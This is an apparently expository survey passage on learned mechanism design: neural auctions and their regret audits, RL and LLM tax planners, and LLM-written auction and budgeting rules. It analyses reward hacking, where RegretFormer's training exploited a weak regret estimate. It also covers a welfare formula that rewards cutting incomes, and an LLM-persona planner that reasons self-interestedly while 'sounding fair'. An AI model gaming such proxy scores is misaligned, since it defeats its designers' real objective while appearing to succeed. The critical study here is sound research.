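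Lying about several items at once may gain more than this bound. Adding up the single-item gains gives a quick estimate of the total, but it can be too high or too low. You et al. instead start a gradient search from the single-item lies. One starting point combines the best lie for every item, and each of the others uses the best lie for one item, so ten items give 11 starting points. For RegretFormer they added 240 more, some random and some made by perturbing the truthful report or the combined lie.

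In small auctions, where they could also try every report on a fine grid, the guided search came within 0.00001 of the true regret. With five bidders and ten items it took 1.2 hours on ALGnet, compared with 217 hours for an intensive random search that reached almost the same figure. For three bidders and ten items, they report:

| Auction | Revenue | Regret, original test | Regret, guided search |
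|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 5.54 | 0.00162 | 0.00162 |
| ALGnet | 5.55 | 0.00156 | 0.00473 |
| RegretFormer | 6.18 | 0.00517 | 0.36580 |

Regret does not change for RegretNet, triples for ALGnet, and becomes about 70 times as large for RegretFormer. With five bidders, RegretNet's regret also rises a little, from 0.00472 to 0.00525.

RegretFormer's revenue lead over RegretNet is 0.64. You et al. do not specify whether the regret figures are totals across bidders or averages per bidder. If the regret of 0.366 is a total, it equals more than half of the lead. If it is an average, the three bidders could gain about 1.1 in total by lying, which exceeds the lead. In either case, much of RegretFormer's apparent advantage may depend on bidders being honest when they would do better to lie.

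A smaller auction, with two bidders and two items, gives even clearer evidence that training optimised a stand-in. When You and colleagues cut the regret budget from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent of revenue, RegretFormer's regret fell from 0.00059 to 0.00004 on the original test, but only from 0.0217 to 0.0183 when measured by the guided search. A designer relying on the original test would have seen regret almost disappear when most of it remained.

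### What the original checks found

In 2022, Ivanov and colleagues had worried that RegretFormer might earn more than its rivals only because its regret was harder to estimate. They tested it with the false reports that worked best against two other networks. With three bidders and ten items, these revealed a regret of 0.00178, less than the 0.00222 found by searching for false reports against RegretFormer directly. They also trained the other networks to imitate RegretFormer, searched for false reports that worked on the imitations, and tried those on the original. They found no sign in either test that they had underestimated RegretFormer's regret, and concluded that the extra revenue was genuine.

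The same check did reveal a problem with a different network, EquivariantNet, an earlier design by Rahme and others. Ivanov and colleagues trained it on auctions of ten different sizes at once, and its revenue averaged 2.89, compared with 2.70 for RegretFormer. But the borrowed lies showed that its regret was higher than estimated, and the researchers called its revenue unrealistically high.

The two sets of results on RegretFormer conflict, but finding a profitable lie is stronger evidence than failing to find one. A false report that gains 0.3 proves a regret of at least 0.3 for those values, as long as the code is correct and the rules permit the report. Ivanov and colleagues generated every lie they tested with an ordinary gradient search, so their tests may all have missed the same profitable lies. But You and colleagues seem to have trained their own copy of RegretFormer, which may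 have been unusually bad. Other researchers could settle this fairly easily by running the guided search on several trained copies.

The reason RegretFormer did so much worse than RegretNet is less clear. A less thorough search during training does not explain it, since RegretFormer's inner search takes 50 steps and RegretNet's takes 25. You et al. say that RegretFormer has a more complicated landscape of lies, with more places for a search to get stuck. A more flexible network can probably represent more rules of this kind, and training will favour them when they raise revenue without a visible penalty.

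### Auctions that are truthful by construction

A designer can avoid estimating regret by searching only rules under which a bidder never gains by lying. The simplest example is RochetNet, which Dütting and colleagues introduced alongside RegretNet. It sells to one buyer from a menu. Each option sets a price and a probability of receiving each item, and the program picks the best option for the buyer according to her bid. Since her bid cannot change the menu, lying cannot get her an option she prefers. In the example with two items, RochetNet trained in under ten minutes and its revenue matched the theoretical optimum of 0.550. Its main limitation is that it handles only one buyer.

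In *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions*, Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson (2022) applied gradient training to the affine maximisers described earlier and allowed outcomes to include lotteries. Their auctions handle several bidders, but the best auction may still lie outside the affine maximiser family.

GemNet extends the menu idea to several bidders. A network generates each bidder's menu using only the other bidders' reports, so nobody can influence their own prices. But two bidders may choose the same item. Scaling back both allocations would not work, because a bidder's report could then affect what they receive other than through their menu choice.

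During training, Wang and colleagues penalise menus that lead bidders to choose more of an item than exists. They then remove the few clashes that remain by changing prices. For a grid of possible values, a mixed-integer program (a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers) finds the smallest price changes that make each bidder prefer an option that is still available. The program also leaves a safety margin, which rules out clashes between grid points because the networks' outputs can change by only a limited amount from one point to the next.

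GemNet needs a lot of computation to provide this guarantee. For two bidders and two items, the simplest version needs 10,000 such programs averaging 2.7 hours each, or about three years if run one after another. By skipping menus without clashes and options that nobody would choose, Wang and colleagues cut this to 3,527 programs of about one second each. But the number of programs still grows exponentially with bidders and items. The method also works only for bidders who value a bundle at the sum of its parts or who want a single item.

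Another approach keeps the approximate auction and proves a limit on how far it departs from truthfulness. *Neural Auctions Compromise Bidder Information* (Stein, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) credits Michael Curry and others with introducing explicit certificates of this kind in 2020. A proven limit on regret would be more useful to a seller than an estimate based on the best lie a search found, although the seller would still have to decide how much regret to accept.

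Exact methods seem to give up some revenue, but re-measuring regret makes the loss look smaller. The table gives results for two bidders and two items. The figures for the Myerson and affine maximiser auctions come from Stein and colleagues, those for GemNet from Wang and colleagues, and the rest from the guided search by You and colleagues. Small differences between the figures mean little, because the researchers trained and tested the auctions separately.

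| Auction | Revenue | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Myerson auction for each item | 0.833 | 0 |
| Affine maximiser with lotteries | 0.868 | 0 |
| GemNet | 0.878 | 0 |
| RegretNet | 0.878 | 0.0003 |
| ALGnet | 0.880 | 0.0007 |
| RegretFormer | 0.902 | 0.0217 |

Wang and colleagues describe GemNet's revenue as slightly below RegretNet's, which they give as 0.908. But they used whichever result was better, RegretNet's or RegretFormer's, and 0.908 matches the figure that Ivanov and colleagues published for RegretFormer. Ivanov and colleagues also warned that RegretFormer's real regret might be higher than they showed. (The text by Wang and colleagues gives GemNet's revenue as 0.898, not 0.878, which would narrow the gap further.) On these figures, the only auction that clearly earns more than GemNet is the one with a large regret.

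Exact truthfulness doesn't provide privacy or anything else the stated objective leaves out. Stein and colleagues assumed that an outsider knows the network and sees who won and what they paid. The outsider could learn about the real bids by searching for bids that would produce the same results. A participant could learn even more because they also know their own bid. This matters to a firm that wants to hide from competitors what it would pay, and the leak reveals more when bidders have an incentive to bid honestly. Adding noise to the results protected bidders better but cost the seller some revenue.

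### Does undetected regret matter?

Exposing RegretFormer's regret took 251 carefully chosen starting points, so amateurs bidding in a single auction might never find the profitable lies. They would then bid honestly, and the seller would actually collect 6.18. This is less plausible in online advertising, where firms bid constantly with software and can see which changes save money. Theorists also usually assume that bidders know the rules, in which case bidders could run the guided search themselves.

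Even if the lies stayed secret, the seller would not have the auction that the objective specified. Under RegretFormer, bidders with the skill to find the lies would get a better deal than honest bidders. If many bidders found them, the seller's revenue could also fall, as it does in the first-price auction.

This is reward hacking, since violating a condition that the designers wanted to keep improved the score. Rahme remarks that guarding against perverse incentives is central to mechanism design but little studied in reinforcement learning. Auction designers evidently need to guard against perverse incentives in their own training scores too.

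The selection view better predicts what training will produce. It predicts rules that are good at "revenue minus the regret that the search can find", and RegretFormer's results fit that description better than "the most revenue with almost no regret". But, as with other reward hacking, the result is a fault only by the designers' standard. The earlier test of correcting the score and retraining would here mean putting the guided search in RegretFormer's inner loop. If the regret then disappeared and revenue fell to about the level of the exact auctions, the weak regret estimate was the cause of the original result. The stated objective would stay the same, because the test corrects only the score, which had been rewarding breaches of the objective's constraint.

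## Tax planners trained against simulated people

If honest bidding is best, a neural auction can treat bidders' behaviour as known and needs only a supply of possible values for training. A planner, meaning a system that sets policy such as tax rates for a population that adapts to it, has to learn how people will respond while it is still learning what to charge. People respond to a tax by working less, changing jobs or moving income from one year to another. Governments cannot try out thousands of tax schedules on real citizens, so researchers build simulated taxpayers. Whoever designs these taxpayers may then influence what the planner ends up pursuing.

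### A world of four builders

Researchers at Harvard and the software company Salesforce published *The AI Economist* in 2020 and a revised version in 2021. In the first version, four simulated workers move around a map and gather wood and stone. They can sell these to each other for coins, or use one unit of each to build a house, which earns coins from outside the simulation. The least skilled worker earns 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled 22.2. Actions cost effort, and each worker learns by reinforcement learning to increase its utility,

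u = (x^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − l,

where x is the worker's coins, l is its total labour, and η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value. Nobody programmed the workers to specialise, but they did. The least skilled gathered materials and sold them, and the most skilled spent almost all its time building.

Each game has ten tax periods. At the start of each period, the planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets, and the same rates apply to every worker. The researchers based the brackets on the US federal income tax. At the end of the period, the simulation collects the tax and shares it equally among the workers. The planner sees what workers own and trade, but not their skill or effort.

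### What counts as a good tax

A social welfare function is a formula that combines everyone's well-being, or income and equality, into one number. The planner can work with any such formula. The researchers mainly used equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the workers' total coins, and equality is

1 − (N/(N − 1)) × Gini, with Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ xᵢ),

where N is the number of workers and xᵢ is worker i's coins after tax. Equality is 1 when everyone has the same and 0 when one worker has everything.

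The product sounds like an even compromise, but multiplying it out shows how it treats each worker. With four workers ranked from poorest (x₁) to richest (x₄), it equals

2x₁ + (4/3)x₂ + (2/3)x₃ + 0·x₄.

The richest worker's coins therefore add nothing to the score. If the workers have 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, the score is about 66.7, and it stays the same if the richest has 100 instead of 40. A high earner can raise the score only by paying tax and buying from the others. The formula also leaves out effort, so exhausting the workers doesn't lower the score as long as they keep earning.

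The second family of formulas does count effort, because it adds up utilities with a weight ωᵢ for each worker: Σᵢ ωᵢuᵢ. *The AI Economist* lists three choices of weights:

- utilitarian: every weight is 1;
- Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls: the poorest worker has a weight of 1 and the others 0;
- inverse-income: each weight is 1 divided by the worker's coins, so poorer workers count for more.

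These labels do not have fixed meanings. In the 2021 version of *The AI Economist*, "utilitarian" means an average of utilities weighted by the inverse of pre-tax income, which is much closer to the third choice than to the first.

### Training both sides at once

The workers and the planner learn at the same time, so each has to adapt to the other's changing behaviour. An untrained planner sets more or less random tax rates. A worker who faces a 90 per cent tax before it has learned to build efficiently may learn that work isn't worth the effort and stop working. The planner then records low welfare for a tax that might have suited experienced workers.

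The 2020 version of *The AI Economist* deals with this in stages:

- Workers first learn to gather, trade and build with no taxes at all.
- The planner then starts setting rates, but with a cap of 10 per cent. The cap rises steadily and reaches 100 per cent after 54 million of the 400 million training steps in this phase.
- Throughout the second phase, the planner earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied, a technique called entropy regularisation.

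The bonus is proportional to the entropy −E[log π(a|s)], where π(a|s) is the probability that the planner chooses rates a in situation s. Entropy is high when many choices remain likely, so the bonus discourages the planner from settling too early on one schedule. The 2021 version also gradually introduces the utility that workers lose by working, and it starts with highly random taxes so that workers experience many rates before the planner begins to optimise fully.

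The stated objective is welfare alone, but the bonus adds a reward for randomness to the score. The bonus is only a training aid, like RegretNet's changing multipliers, but it can affect the finished planner. Planners with high entropy did worse when the researchers later tried their taxes on people, so the researchers chose a schedule from training runs with a small bonus.

### Beating the economist's formula

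Most of these studies compare the planner with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best tax rate on an extra coin earned at income z as

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + α(z)e(z)).

G(z) is the average welfare weight of people who earn more than z. The elasticity e(z) is how strongly income responds when people keep a larger share of each extra coin. α(z) is the ratio of the amount of income near z, where the tax discourages work, to the number of people above z, who pay more without being discouraged. If G is 0.4 and α is 1.5, an elasticity of 0.2 gives a tax rate of 67 per cent, and an elasticity of 0.5 gives 44 per cent.

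The Saez formula assumes a simple economy in which the planner sets taxes once and each worker then chooses how much to work, without affecting the others. The 2021 version of *The AI Economist* tested a learned planner in such an economy, and its tax rates and the resulting welfare closely matched those under the formula. This is good evidence that the training method can find a known optimum.

In the full building game, the 2020 planner scored 16 per cent higher than the Saez formula on equality times productivity. Compared with no taxes, it raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent. Part of its advantage over Saez came from trade, because the best builder bought more materials from the poorer workers and gathered fewer itself than it did under the Saez taxes.

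However, the two methods had different objectives. The researchers gave the Saez formula inverse-income weights and acknowledged that it does not explicitly maximise equality times productivity, though they found that these weights tend to improve it. Some of the 16 per cent gain may therefore come from the choice of measure rather than a better search. The 2021 version reports a gain of 12 per cent on the same measure in one four-worker map, and 8 per cent on inverse-income-weighted welfare. The 8 per cent figure is probably the fairer comparison, because Saez's formula is meant for weighted sums of utilities.

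Rawat (2026) warns more generally in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings and starting point, and can settle on a poor policy without any sign that something is wrong. It also depends on an accurate simulator. The one-step test addresses the risk of an undetected poor policy in a simple economy, but the building game has no known optimum to check against.

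### Workers who dodge taxes

The simulated workers also learned to avoid tax by alternating between periods of high and low earnings. This reduces their total tax when the rate falls at higher incomes. Suppose the tax is 40 per cent on the first 50 coins earned in a period and 10 per cent on anything above that. A worker who earns 50 coins in each of two periods pays 40 in total, but one who earns 100 and then nothing pays 25.

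Workers used the dodge under both the Saez taxes and the learned ones, and the learned planner kept its lead. Because the planner trained alongside these workers, its score already reflected the revenue lost to the dodge. The planner could not have accounted for dodges that the simulation made impossible, such as moving abroad or hiding cash.

### Trying the taxes on people

The researchers then recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Groups of four played five-minute games for real money under four tax systems: no taxes, the US federal rates, the Saez rates and a schedule from the learned planner, which the researchers called "Camelback" because of its shape. Camelback had fixed rates, so the experiment did not test a planner that changes taxes as conditions change. The researchers divided the income limits of every bracket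 by three because people earned much less than the simulated workers.

The learned schedule did about as well as the Saez and federal rates on equality times productivity, and significantly better than no taxes. It significantly beat all three on inverse-income-weighted welfare. The claim that the learned taxes are better than Saez's therefore depends on the welfare function. But the first result comes from a batch of 51 games and the second from a separate batch of 60, so some of the difference may be due to the players.

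Two other choices complicate the comparison. The researchers removed trading, which had been one source of the learned planner's advantage, because they could not make a trading screen that people found usable. They also discarded 14 of the 125 games because the players earned fewer than 1,000 coins in total. They set this cutoff mainly to exclude games with connection problems or inactive players, but it could also have excluded games in which the tax made people give up.

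Human players also often blocked each other's access to materials or trapped one another in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. The researchers found the results encouraging but did not endorse the schedule for use in a real economy.

### Taxpayers made of text

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces both the workers and the planner with a language model. Each of 100 simulated workers gets a skill level from a curve fitted to US census survey data for 2023. Each also gets a persona, a short biography that the language model writes from demographic statistics. One persona describes a 32-year-old entrepreneur who works more than 60 hours a week and feels that higher taxes punish success. Another describes a teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more.

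At each step, a worker reads its recent history and chooses how many hours to work. The workers and the planner learn only through their prompts, which record what each has tried and how well it went. The language model itself does not change during the simulation. Once per tax year, the planner reads summaries of incomes and utilities, recent welfare scores, and the best tax rates so far, and may then move each rate by up to 20 percentage points. It is instructed to try a range of rates first and later to stay with whichever scored highest.

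The tax year has to be long enough for workers to adjust before the planner judges the result. Karten and colleagues compared several lengths:

| Steps per tax year | Total steps in the run | Share of the best possible welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 90.0% |

The runs with short tax years were also shorter overall, so the table does not isolate the effect of the tax year's length. But workers' utility stopped improving within about 120 steps of a tax change, which supports the choice of a 128-step tax year. Removing the instruction to settle on a good schedule lowered the planner's result from 84.9 to 63.0 per cent. The 90 per cent figure is for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4o reached 98.2 per cent.

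*Simulating Tax Policy* (Kleiner, 2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis by one of the team, describes how they calculated the true optimum for a simple case. A program tries every combination of 11 tax rates per bracket and 11 choices of labour per worker. With two brackets and two workers, that is 14,641 combinations. With 100 workers there are too many to try, so the team again used Saez as the benchmark for larger simulations.

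### Which Saez?

Karten and colleagues make conflicting claims about how their planner compares with Saez tax schedules. In the abstract, they claim that the planner improves welfare relative to Saez solutions, but in their list of contributions they claim only similar welfare. In their detailed results, the Saez schedules do better in both settings they tested. With seven brackets, the language model's taxes raised the welfare score 93 per cent above its level under current US rates, while the Saez schedule raised it by 114 per cent. Overall, they put the planner within 10 to 35 per cent of the Saez optimum.

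Kleiner had reported the opposite, that the learned taxes beat Saez's. His Saez schedule used elasticities economists had estimated from real American taxpayers. For its benchmark, the later paper's team made small changes to the taxes the language model had found and measured how the simulated workers responded. In the seven-bracket case, they kept the best of these variations. A formula based on the wrong responses is easier to beat, so the change of benchmark probably explains much of the disagreement.

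The later benchmark is a stricter test of the planner, but it also had an advantage because it started from the planner's own solution. The detailed results support the modest claim that a language model can find fairly good taxes for this population from past scores alone, but not the claim in the paper's abstract.

### A welfare score that can reward poverty

The welfare formula that Karten and colleagues print is

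SWF = Σᵢ uᵢ/zᵢ,

where uᵢ is a worker's utility and zᵢ is their income before tax. Dividing by income is supposed to give more weight to the poor. But the weight changes whenever income does, so a planner can improve the score by reducing people's incomes. A worker with a utility of 10 and an income of 100 contributes 0.10. If their utility falls to 8 and their income to 50, they contribute 0.16. This is arithmetic on the formula, not a result that the team reported.

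Taxes could produce this effect. Suppose many identical workers each earn 10 coins an hour, and their utility is their income after tax and rebates minus 0.125 times the square of their hours. Kleiner uses a utility function of this general form, though the numbers here are invented. Each worker ignores their own tiny effect on the rebate, and everyone gets back exactly what they paid. A flat tax then has these effects:

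| Tax rate | Hours worked | Income | Utility | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 400 | 200 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 20 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 4 | 40 | 38 | 0.95 |

The score nearly doubles while utility falls by about four fifths. This example has no inequality to correct, so the higher tax benefits no one.

The software could have avoided the problem by rescaling the weights to add up to one, as the 2020 version of *The AI Economist* does when it measures inverse-income welfare. In the example, each worker would then have the same weight at every tax rate, and the score would fall along with utility. But the line of code that Kleiner prints from the project's planner file in May 2025 divides each worker's utility by their income, or by 1 if their income is less than 1, and adds up the results without rescaling the weights.

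The minimum of 1 prevents division by zero but creates another loophole. Someone who earns nothing and lives on a rebate of 100 coins has a utility of 100 under Kleiner's formula and adds 100 to the score, as much as 200 of the untaxed workers in the table combined. The score would therefore strongly reward a planner for pushing a few people out of work and giving them large rebates.

Rescaling only partly solves the problem. Suppose one worker has a utility of 10 and an income of 100, and another has a utility of 5 and an income of 50. The rescaled score is 6.67. If the first worker's utility falls to 9 and income to 50, the score rises to 7, even though the first worker is worse off and the second is no better off. It would be safer to fix each worker's weight before the planner acts, for example according to skill, so that taxes could not change it.

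The published results show no sign of a collapse. Karten and colleagues report that total labour held up and the distribution of pre-tax income stayed stable, while the taxes shifted after-tax income towards lower brackets. In their three-bracket test, though, the higher-scoring Saez schedule had higher rates, and people worked less under it. The score alone does not show how much of the schedule's lead came from helping poorer workers and how much from smaller incomes in the denominator. Reporting average utility and average income alongside the score would help separate the two.

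### Electing the planner

In another version of the simulation, workers vote at the end of each tax year on who should set the taxes. Candidates publish a platform and their reasoning. In Kleiner's version, the winner is one of the workers, who continues to work while in office and does not have to keep any promises.

Karten and colleagues report that with three workers, two repeatedly elected each other, and the third worker's utility stayed about 25 per cent below theirs. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year. Welfare rose sharply when a good tax schedule was introduced and fell gradually under poor ones. The team suggest that this turnover can do better than a fixed optimal tax when people want different things, because elections keep bringing in new ideas.

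The workers can vote a planner out but cannot change the welfare formula. Kleiner also tells every planner, elected or not, to maximise that formula, which is hard to reconcile with two workers enriching themselves at the expense of a third. In a sample platform, one candidate reasons that its plan "keeps my reinvestment margin high while sounding fair to the median voter". If such reasoning guides an elected planner's choices, the planner pursues its persona's interests, although the formula still measures how well the economy does.

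All of these voters are the same language model with different biographies. Their elections show what the model associates with entrepreneurs and teachers, which may not match how real ones vote. The model's assumptions about fairness could also affect its decisions as planner. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests how language models distribute resources across a simulated society, and describes the values that guide such decisions as largely unexamined.

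### When the people are part of the formula

The welfare formula defines what counts as a better result, but which taxes achieve it depends on how the simulated people behave. In Saez's formula, the welfare weights enter through G, while α and e describe the population. In the earlier example, raising the elasticity, e, from 0.2 to 0.5 cut the best tax rate from 67 to 44 per cent with the weights unchanged. Whoever builds a simulation chooses the conditions behind that elasticity, such as how tiring work is and whether workers can trade.

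This gives the simulation's designers a lot of influence over the taxes. The 2020 version of *The AI Economist* warns that someone could manipulate a larger version of the system to increase inequality and hide this behind the AI's results. One way would be to leave the welfare formula alone and make simulated high earners more sensitive to tax. Taxing them heavily would then do little good in the simulation.

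Even so, equality times productivity can be calculated for any population of workers, because it depends only on their coins. The simulated people influence which taxes the planner chooses without changing this objective, which the researchers wrote. A critic could apply the same formula to a more realistic population and see whether the taxes still did well.

Formulas based on utility are different because the designers also invent the utilities. In one set of simulations by Karten and colleagues, a language model judges whether each worker is satisfied with their taxes. Dissatisfaction carries a penalty large enough that a tax one bracket out of line halves the worker's utility. In their example, an entrepreneur wants to keep at least 65 per cent of each extra dollar, keeps 68, and is satisfied. If the biography in the prompt led the model to set the target at 75 per cent, the same tax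 would make the entrepreneur dissatisfied and lower the welfare score, even though nobody's income or hours had changed. The planner could then raise the score by cutting the entrepreneur's taxes.

Whoever writes the biographies therefore writes part of the objective. Arguably, the principal accepted whatever the simulated people want by choosing a formula based on utility. That argument is reasonable if the principal has read the biographies and knows how the model interprets them, but less convincing when the language model writes the biographies itself. The biographies also give real taxpayers no authority over the objective, because no actual entrepreneur or teacher has agreed to them. Koster and colleagues at least trained their virtual players on records of real people's choices.

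The weights in the formula are contentious too. In *The Welfare of Nations*, Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues (2024) worked backwards from existing taxes and benefits to the welfare weights that would justify them. In preliminary results, they found that the French system puts more weight on people with low incomes, and the American system more on people with high incomes. If they are right, a planner that weights people by the inverse of their income would pursue a different objective from the one implicit in current American policy, even if it simulated Americans perfectly.

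Researchers could separate the effects of the simulated population and the welfare function by retraining a planner on several populations with the same function, then on one population with several functions. If the taxes change more across populations, the choice of simulated people deserves at least as much scrutiny as the choice of welfare function. The 2020 human experiment does not answer this question because the researchers used a tax schedule learned from simulated workers and did not retrain it on human play.

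## Language models that write the rules

The planner in the LLM Economist only chooses tax rates, because people have already fixed the brackets and decided how to share the revenue. A language model can also write a complete rule, either as computer code or in plain English. People can read such a rule, unlike a neural auction, and this should help the principal stay in charge. But a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, and it might bring aims to the design that nobody stated.

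### The model writes one function

Liu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind Taobao's Deep Neural Auction) treat mechanism design as a programming task and divide the work between a language model and people. For an auction of one item, the parts are:

- The model writes a function that takes the bids and gives a score to each bidder and to keeping the item. The highest score decides who gets it, if anyone does.
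- People write a fixing rule, which changes the outcome wherever the function would let a bidder gain by lying.
- People also write the evaluation function, which runs the repaired auction on thousands of random sets of bids and averages the revenue.

The search uses FunSearch, a system from 2024 that evolves short programs. In each round, the software picks earlier functions, favouring those with high scores, and shows them to the model with a description of the task. It may add an instruction to write a shorter function or try a completely different form. The model writes a new function, and the software repairs it, scores it and stores it for later rounds. The software also keeps separate populations of functions and restarts the weaker ones, so that the search does not settle too early on one idea.

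The model is not asked to set payments because Myerson showed that in a truthful auction where losers pay nothing, the choice of winner also determines the price, which is the lowest bid that would still have won. This works only if the function that chooses the winner is monotone, meaning that a winner who raises her bid still wins.

Language models do not always write monotone functions. Liu and colleagues print a non-monotone example for two bidders with bids between 0 and 1. Each bidder's score is their bid times 1 − d, where d is the gap between the bids, and the score for keeping the item is d/2.

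| Rival's bid | Bidder's bid | Bidder's score | Rival's score | Score for keeping the item | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.15 | Bidder wins |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.35 | No sale |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.05 | Bidder wins |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Bidder wins |

A bidder who values the item at 0.9 gets nothing by bidding honestly against a rival who bids 0.2, but could win by bidding 0.5. The fixing rule removes this incentive to underbid. It starts from the highest possible bid, 1, and lowers it in tiny steps until the bidder no longer wins. That bid becomes her price, and if her real bid is no higher, the item stays unsold. She pays 0.4 against a rival bid of 0.4, because she wins at every bid above that. If the rival bids 0.2, even a bid of 1 loses, so the repaired auction never sells to her.

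Under this formula, a bid of 1 wins only if the rival bids more than one third. The repaired auction is therefore a second-price auction with no sale whenever the lower bid is below one third. It can never earn more than an ordinary second-price auction, which makes the same sales at the same prices, plus some others. (This follows from the printed code; the team did not report it.) The lost sales lower the function's score, which makes the search more likely to discard it.

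### Finding a formula or remembering it

Liu and colleagues first tried a problem that Myerson had already solved. The adjusted value that his optimal auction gives to a bid v, known as the "virtual valuation", is

r(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v),

where F(v) is the probability that a bidder's value is at most v, and f(v) is the density of values around v. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is 2v − 1, which is positive only above 0.5. That is why the best two-bidder auction described earlier has a minimum price of 0.5. The models had to write this conversion in at most five lines of code, with F and f available as ready-made functions.

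GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI model, needed about 200 rounds to find the right formula. It tried v, v + f(v) − F(v), v − F(v)/f(v) and many other combinations before reaching it, then kept exploring before settling on it. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o produced the formula in one or two rounds and cited Myerson when asked to explain it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the stronger models drew on existing knowledge, and acknowledge that this would help little with an unsolved problem.

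GPT-4o's recall depended on the prompt's opening sentence, which told the model that it was a mechanism design expert. When the researchers removed that sentence, GPT-4o went back to searching, much as GPT-3.5-Turbo had. The sentence states no objective and leaves the score unchanged, but it affected where the search began. If a problem has one best answer, a worse start only slows the search, but if several rules score equally well, as the tied prices did in the earlier pricing problem, such wording could affect which of them the search returns.

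All of these models are now outdated. Nobody seems to have published the same test on models from 2026. It would probably show little, because newer models have probably learned the formula even better. A useful test would need a problem whose answer has not been published.

### Two harder problems

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism can collect money that nobody may keep, as in the earlier bridge example. Liu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a rule that returns as much of this money as possible. In their setup, four people bid for two identical items. Each person wants only one, and their values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The two highest bidders win and each pay the third-highest bid, so the total collected averages 0.8. The model's function calculates each person's refund from the other three bids, so nobody can raise their own refund by lying.

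Refunds must also never exceed the money collected. Suppose the mechanism collects 0.8, but the function assigns refunds of 0.05 to one bidder and 0.35 to each of three others, for a total of 1.1. Removing the extra 0.3 equally would take 0.075 from each bidder, which is more than the first bidder's whole refund. The fixing rule instead takes the first bidder's 0.05 and about 0.083 from each of the others. A bidder's own bid can affect the size of their cut, which would bring back a reason to lie, so the rule calculates the cut for every bid they might have made and applies the largest.

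| Source of the refund rule | Average total refund | Approximate share of the money collected |
|---|---|---|
| Existing formula (half the lowest of the other bids) | 0.494 | 62% |
| Language model, scored on total refunds | 0.584 | 73% |
| Language model, scored on resemblance to a neural network | 0.592 | 74% |
| The neural network itself | 0.625 | 78% |

The resemblance score rewarded the language model's functions for giving refunds close to those of a version of RegretNet that the researchers had trained on the refund problem. The score did not include the total refund, yet the resulting function returned slightly more money than the one the model had evolved specifically to return money. The principal's objective influenced the function only through the network's training, so the search would also have rewarded copying the network's faults.

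The choice of language model affected the results even when the scoring method stayed the same. Llama-3.1-70B did worse after 4,000 rounds than DeepSeek-V3 did in fewer than 1,000, although Llama's search might have improved with more time.

Liu and colleagues also tried an auction of one item to two bidders with correlated values, so each bid carries information about the other bidder's value. With three or more such bidders, finding even a nearly optimal auction without lotteries is computationally hard, but efficient methods exist for two. The language model's rules, written in readable code, earned 0.3857 on average under both ways of scoring, the same as a standard version of Myerson's auction. RegretNet earned 0.3878, about half a per cent more, though some of that lead may come from its remaining regret.

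### Dividing a city's budget

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on projects such as parks and clinics, and a rule decides which of them the city funds. Thach, Sha and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, used GPT-4o mini, by then an old model, to write such rules. Their system, LLMRule, works in these steps:

- The model writes a formula that gives every project a priority, with a short description in English.
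- Software funds the projects in order of priority, as long as it can afford them, and scores the results on a set of past elections.
- It picks parents for the next round, favouring the higher-ranked rules, and asks the model to combine or modify them.
- It keeps the best of the old and new rules. If the top scores stop improving, it asks the model to write new instructions for creating rules.

The score combines welfare and fairness. Welfare is the voters' total satisfaction as a fraction of the maximum any choice of projects could give them. Fairness concerns groups of voters who want the same thing. Suppose a city has a budget of 100,000 and 30 per cent of voters approve a playground that costs 25,000. Their share of the budget, 30,000, would pay for it, so each of them should get at least as much satisfaction from the final choice as the playground would have given them. A city cannot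 always satisfy every such group, so Thach and colleagues take the worst-served member of each group, calculate the fraction of the deserved satisfaction that person receives, cap it at 1, and average over the groups. A rule loses a full point in any election where this average falls below a chosen threshold.

The researchers collected 617 real elections from the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands. The model's rules evolved on small elections, and they tested these rules on others, including many with at least 1,000 voters. The table shows some results for the 225 large elections in which voters simply approved projects. Here, a voter's satisfaction is the amount of money spent on projects they approved.

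| Rule | Welfare | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible welfare | 1.000 | 0.536 |
| Fund the most-approved projects first | 0.971 | 0.686 |
| LLMRule | 0.814 | 0.901 |
| Method of Equal Shares, with a second step to spend leftover money | 0.797 | 0.927 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 0.695 | 0.956 |

The Method of Equal Shares and Sequential Phragmén are established rules for representing groups in proportion to their size. LLMRule achieved slightly higher welfare but slightly lower fairness than Equal Shares, so whether it is better depends on how a city weighs the two.

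LLMRule's advantage shrank when a voter's satisfaction was measured by how many of the projects they approved were funded by the city. In large elections, LLMRule scored 0.986 on welfare, and a simple rule that funds the most-approved projects first scored 0.984. The simple rule was also fairer, scoring 0.967 against LLMRule's 0.941. When voters gave points to projects instead, LLMRule scored 0.972 on welfare and the simple rule 0.961, and both were almost perfectly fair.

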